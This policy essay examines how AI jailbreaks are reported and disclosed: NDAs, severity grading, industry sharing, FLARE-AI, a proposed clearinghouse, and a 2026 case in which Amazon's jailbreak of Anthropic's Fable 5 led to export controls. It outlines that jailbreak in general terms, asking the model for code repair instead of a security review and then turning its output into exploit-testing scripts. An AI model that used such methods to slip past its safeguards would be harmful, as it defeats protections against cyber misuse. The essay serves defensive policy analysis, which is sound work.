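Reporting a flaw to everyone by hand is tedious. The forms in the survey have between 7 and 53 fields and categorise flaws differently. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that some of these forms existed. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some people instead post the jailbreak on social media, where both attackers and developers can see it.

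### The case for secrecy

A report of a biology jailbreak has to include evidence, and the best evidence is the model's dangerous answers. Those answers stay dangerous after the developer blocks the prompt that produced them. Even Barton-Cooper's private email to SpaceXAI included the instructions for a chemical weapon only in redacted form. Sending sexual images of children as evidence may itself be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

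Anyone who sees an attack prompt can use it until the flaw is fixed, and every extra recipient might leak it. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of leaking a prompt during an embargo, independently of the others. Telling 12 companies then carries a 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%, risk of a leak. The 2% is invented, but the PHP2Shell embargo, which also had many recipients, did leak.

A developer may also want to keep a prompt secret after fixing the flaw, because a reworded version may still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. They would let NDAs cover harmful answers and full prompts, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.

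Their version keeps most of the safety benefit. It mainly stops the company from hiding that someone broke its safeguards and how long the repair took. Companies have a commercial reason to hide this because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

Strict NDAs may also drive researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a Hacker News user who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". If such people do something else, the developer loses some free expertise, and if they publish or sell a jailbreak they find, the NDA has made a leak more likely. Nobody has counted how many people do either.

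### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

The companies grade the reports they receive, often by rules that the researcher can't see. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has contacts at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers still dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them. FAR.AI has an interest in having its findings rated as severe, and the developers have an interest in playing them down, which is a good reason to have someone else do the grading.

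Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published after Fable 5 returned, would at least provide a common set of rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop it, according to Quartz (2026). The scale has five levels, from "None" to "Critical", and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores zero, however well it works otherwise. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because any scanner can find Log4Shell.

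Otherwise, the scores for the four factors (capability gain, breadth, ease of use in an attack, and discoverability) add up to a minimum level. A company can raise the level if it thinks the formula understates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. This makes it harder to set the level too low, though the company can still give the individual factors low scores.

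Because secrecy lowers the discoverability score, the same jailbreak may get a lower level when its finder cooperates. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But if a company uses the levels to decide what to fix first, a finder who keeps quiet could wait longer for a fix than one who posts the method online. The company could avoid this by ranking repairs by how dangerous each jailbreak would be if it leaked.

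### Sharing among developers

The largest American developers have a private way to share jailbreaks. They share them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Meserole (2026), its director, listed its six members in June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples of these flaws.

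In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories" and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. This is some evidence against the view that competitors never share reports. But the Forum didn't say how many jailbreaks members had shared, how soon after discovery, or whether any member had fixed one as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much members use the agreement.

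In the example, OpenAI could use the agreement to warn Anthropic and Google, but SpaceXAI, Mistral and DeepSeek aren't members. The Frontier Model Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other AI companies. In May, it called for clearer rules and protections to encourage companies to share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), which suggests that some still see legal or commercial risks in sharing.

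### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, released on July 1, 2026, so that someone who finds a flaw could notify everyone with one report. They designed it with comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The user first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual abuse of children. FLARE-AI doesn't handle reports in the last category and directs the user to the proper authorities.

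For everything else, FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the models involved. The user can send them the report or just download it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, so an attacker who broke into it wouldn't find a store of unfixed jailbreaks. But the recipients do have copies, and some recipients may be easier to break into than FLARE-AI.

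One possible recipient is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists at CERT/CC and its parent institute's AI incident team review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a catalogue number and publish a note about it.

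FLARE-AI would be the first route for reporting the biology jailbreak that could reach all four companies and the firms that use their models. But at its July launch it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. CERT/CC also can't make a developer act, and Inception reportedly still worked on Claude long after CERT/CC published a note about it.

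### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

When Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, finds a security vulnerability, it normally reports it privately first. It may publish behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation and bad responses to people in a mental-health crisis, without warning the developer. Publicity about these flaws can help people choose a safer product and gives criminals little they can use, so there is often no reason to wait.

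Transluce treats most weaknesses in a model's safeguards as behavioural flaws, but it treats universal jailbreaks and the most severe failures involving hacking or biology as security vulnerabilities. If one of these vulnerabilities might affect other systems, Transluce may also tell the developers of those systems. It may give no notice to a company that doesn't promise legal protection to researchers or has a record of retaliating against them.

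Transluce counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if the developer could feasibly make a specific technical fix, yet it gives universal jailbreaks as an example. A developer that shares Google's view of jailbreaks could argue that most of them don't meet this definition. The 60-day limit then wouldn't apply in the cases where a firm deadline would be most useful.

When Transluce tests a model under special access, the developer may also require an NDA that overrides parts of the policy. Evaluators often need that access to do their best work, so findings that depend on it may be the hardest to publish.

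### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports year-round, verify submitters' identities and grade every report by the same standard. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish with credit, pay them from a fund provided by the developers, and release figures on how quickly each model's developer fixes jailbreaks.

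In the example, the researcher would send one report, and all four companies would get the jailbreak on the same day. The clearinghouse could also collect the dates needed to study whether publication speeds up fixes. No outsider can study this properly now.

A clearinghouse would be an attractive target, though, because grading reports and checking fixes would require it to hold working prompts for many models, including some for flaws that nobody had fixed. Longpre and colleagues warn about this danger in any system that collects flaws in one place. A clearinghouse could reduce the danger by keeping the models' dangerous answers offline and deleting them after grading, but it would still need the prompts to test repairs.

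It would also have to decide which developers to trust. A universal jailbreak might work on models from dozens of companies in several countries, and some of them may have poor security. Sending all of them a jailbreak for biological weapons increases the chance of a leak, but leaving some out puts their users, and anyone those users might harm, at risk. CERT/CC has long made such choices about software flaws, but most of those flaws take more skill to exploit than a leaked jailbreak.

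The deadline may be the weakest part of the proposal. A responsible clearinghouse couldn't publish a working prompt for weapons instructions just because one company had missed the deadline, and the company would know that. The clearinghouse could instead publish the company's name, the severity grade and the number of days without a fix. That would put some pressure on the company without revealing the method, although it would also show attackers which model was worth trying.

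Published figures could also mislead. Suppose 500 people test one model and find ten jailbreaks, while 20 people test another and find two. The first model has five times as many reported jailbreaks, even though each one took five times as many testers to find. A company that invited more testing would look worse unless the clearinghouse also published how much testing each model received.

Identity checks would deter some people who find jailbreaks. Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a person without legal protection has a reason to stay anonymous. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymity. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and require identification only from people who want to be paid.

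The payments and shared repairs would work only if developers joined the clearinghouse, and those that now ignore reports have the least reason to join. But the clearinghouse could still send a report to a company that hadn't joined and record whether it replied. It could also build on CERT/CC, which already has staff and procedures for notifying many companies at once.

Academic defence researchers would still be left out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse host training data for developers' filters, but they don't propose giving academics access to it. Vetted researchers could test defences on the data holders' computers without downloading the prompts, much as Rahman and colleagues suggest for research on attacks. That would help a doctoral student whom no attack paper's author had contacted.

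## What happens when a decision rests on an attack report that outsiders cannot read?

Recipients of a private report can act on it before anyone else can check it. In June 2026 the US government acted on a private report by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5 has filters meant to keep the public from using those skills. Only a small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the Fable launch several times and officials hadn't objected.

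Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking skills of every leading model were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

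On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

### What each side says about June 12

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be the administration's AI czar, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, by Sacks's account, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly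 imposed the controls. Sacks said the government wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to pull the model.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so even the developer wasn't certain which report the order was based on.

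Both accounts say the government asked Anthropic to act and Anthropic declined, but they differ over how much warning and information the company had. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so Anthropic could have started on a fix before the government called. But its improved filter wasn't ready until the end of the month. If the deadline was 90 minutes, withdrawing the model was the only way to meet it.

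Officials had other reasons to worry. One told Axios that they didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said a pause would have prevented the order. Trust was already low, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked.

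The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. The evidence for this is unclear. If the evidence was good, the hurry was much easier to justify, and people who argued only about Amazon's report were missing part of the government's case.

### The only outside reader

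Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her company, Luta Security, helps organisations handle reports of flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

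By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She judged this to be ordinary defensive work that any useful model must be able to do.

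On June 30, Anthropic described the report a little differently, saying that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Moussouris and Anthropic may mean the same code, since a script can test a repair by trying the attack and checking that it fails. "Exploit" sounds much more alarming than "test", and only someone with the report can check which word fits the code.

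According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that Anthropic's choice of her as reader might have inflamed tensions. Her politics don't affect whether she described the report accurately. But Anthropic wanted a mild verdict and also chose who would give the verdict, which would be a problem with any reader.

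Some invented numbers show how much the selection of experts can matter. Suppose one in ten such reports is serious, and experts judge a report correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. If one expert calls a report minor, there is a 2.7% chance that it is serious. If a company consults three experts and publishes one favourable opinion without mentioning the others, the chance is 5.2%. If the company and the government each choose an expert and both experts call the report minor, the chance falls to 0.7%. There is no sign that Anthropic sought several opinions and published only a favourable one, but agreement from a second expert chosen by the government would have made Moussouris's verdict more convincing.

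### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with other models. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained almost nothing from the outputs in Amazon's report.

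The comparison is weaker evidence about the method. Using the same rewording on harder code might have led Fable 5 to find a flaw that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the method exposed no skills unique to Mythos, but outsiders couldn't test this. By June 15, Moussouris's description had given them a rough idea of how the method worked, but Fable 5 was offline.

Schneier (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that the restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Schneier and Moussouris could both be right, because Anthropic's filters include a safety margin, so a user can get past them without reaching anything dangerous.

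About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper. They could say from experience what other models can do, but they had to rely on her or Anthropic for what the report contained.

Their letter also says that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but that the order took "the best capabilities" away from defenders. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if other models are about as good, defenders lost little by switching. Both could be true if Mythos-class models are better mainly at hard tasks, such as chaining several flaws into an attack, but those are the skills that worried the government.

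On the public evidence, officials probably overrated the report. If they had run its examples through a few older models, they would have seen how little the jailbreak added, and the Commerce Department already had people at CAISI who could run that test. Officials may still have had secret evidence that justified the order. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "a transparent, risk-based process". Under such a process, officials could keep the prompts private and still publish the results of the comparison.

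A private report can be underrated as easily as overrated. If only the developer has a copy, the developer can call the jailbreak narrow and nobody else can contradict it. Amazon prevented this by telling the government as well as Anthropic, though the government then seems to have overrated the report.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter to the company. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

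Moussouris had written that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. Anthropic's improved filter showed that she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but she was right that a fix would hinder harmless coding work. Defenders had no access to the model for 18 days, and it was slightly less useful when it returned.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began working with other companies on the severity scale for jailbreaks. It isn't clear how much the filter mattered to the government compared with these promises. The dispute also affected OpenAI, which was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

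### Pliny's universal jailbreak

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, announced a universal jailbreak but withheld it. This claim is harder to judge than Amazon's, because a screenshot of one answer can't show that a jailbreak is universal. A developer that dismisses the claim may leave a serious weakness open, but one that believes it may spend weeks looking for a jailbreak that barely works.

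Someone in Pliny's position could support the claim without revealing the method. A neutral referee could choose 20 harmful requests after the announcement and see only the model's answers. If the jailbreak worked on all 20, the referee could be 95% confident that it works on at least 86% of similar requests. This would take far less computation than a cryptographic proof, though the public would have to trust the referee.

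The developer of a hosted model may be able to find a withheld jailbreak without the finder's help. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. Anyone who tests one on Fable 5 leaves a copy in the company's logs, although its staff still have to find it. Other developers whose models have the same weakness don't have those logs. If a developer quietly blocks the jailbreak, outsiders without the prompt can't confirm the fix.

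### Weaknesses that AI found in cryptography

A similar problem arose in December 2026 over attacks found by AI, rather than attacks on AI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government and restricted access to the findings. In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

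Anthropic had published some earlier findings in full. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that the attack was easy to check because anyone with the code could run it against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys. Publishing it was also fairly safe, since no working system used HAWK. The December findings, however, affect encryption that people already use, which can take years to replace.

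The government's warnings were hard to interpret. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal bodies said the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" in which some people feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

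Experts had to guess as well. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects several of their attempts:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both of the main encryption methods on today's web were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves.
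- Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

If Valsorda is right, the official advice gave away part of the secret. If not, some organisations may replace the wrong systems first.

Defenders can do more without the details of this attack than without those of a jailbreak. The companies say the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses. An organisation can move to those standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak. But it can't replace everything at once, and it needs the algorithm's name to decide where to start. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will cause outages in important systems by rushing the change.

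Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Still, two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports her point because a third group could well do the same.

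Secrecy can help only until another group finds the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite Goldwasser in defending their research, plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but many organisations will take longer. If another group finds the weaknesses before those organisations finish, they will be exposed without having known which systems to replace first.

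The government has tried to slow the research anyway. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already shut the work down and has proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Soghoian instead wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to speak publicly. Clearances would make that harder, because they normally require US citizenship and many of the people best able to check the findings are not American.
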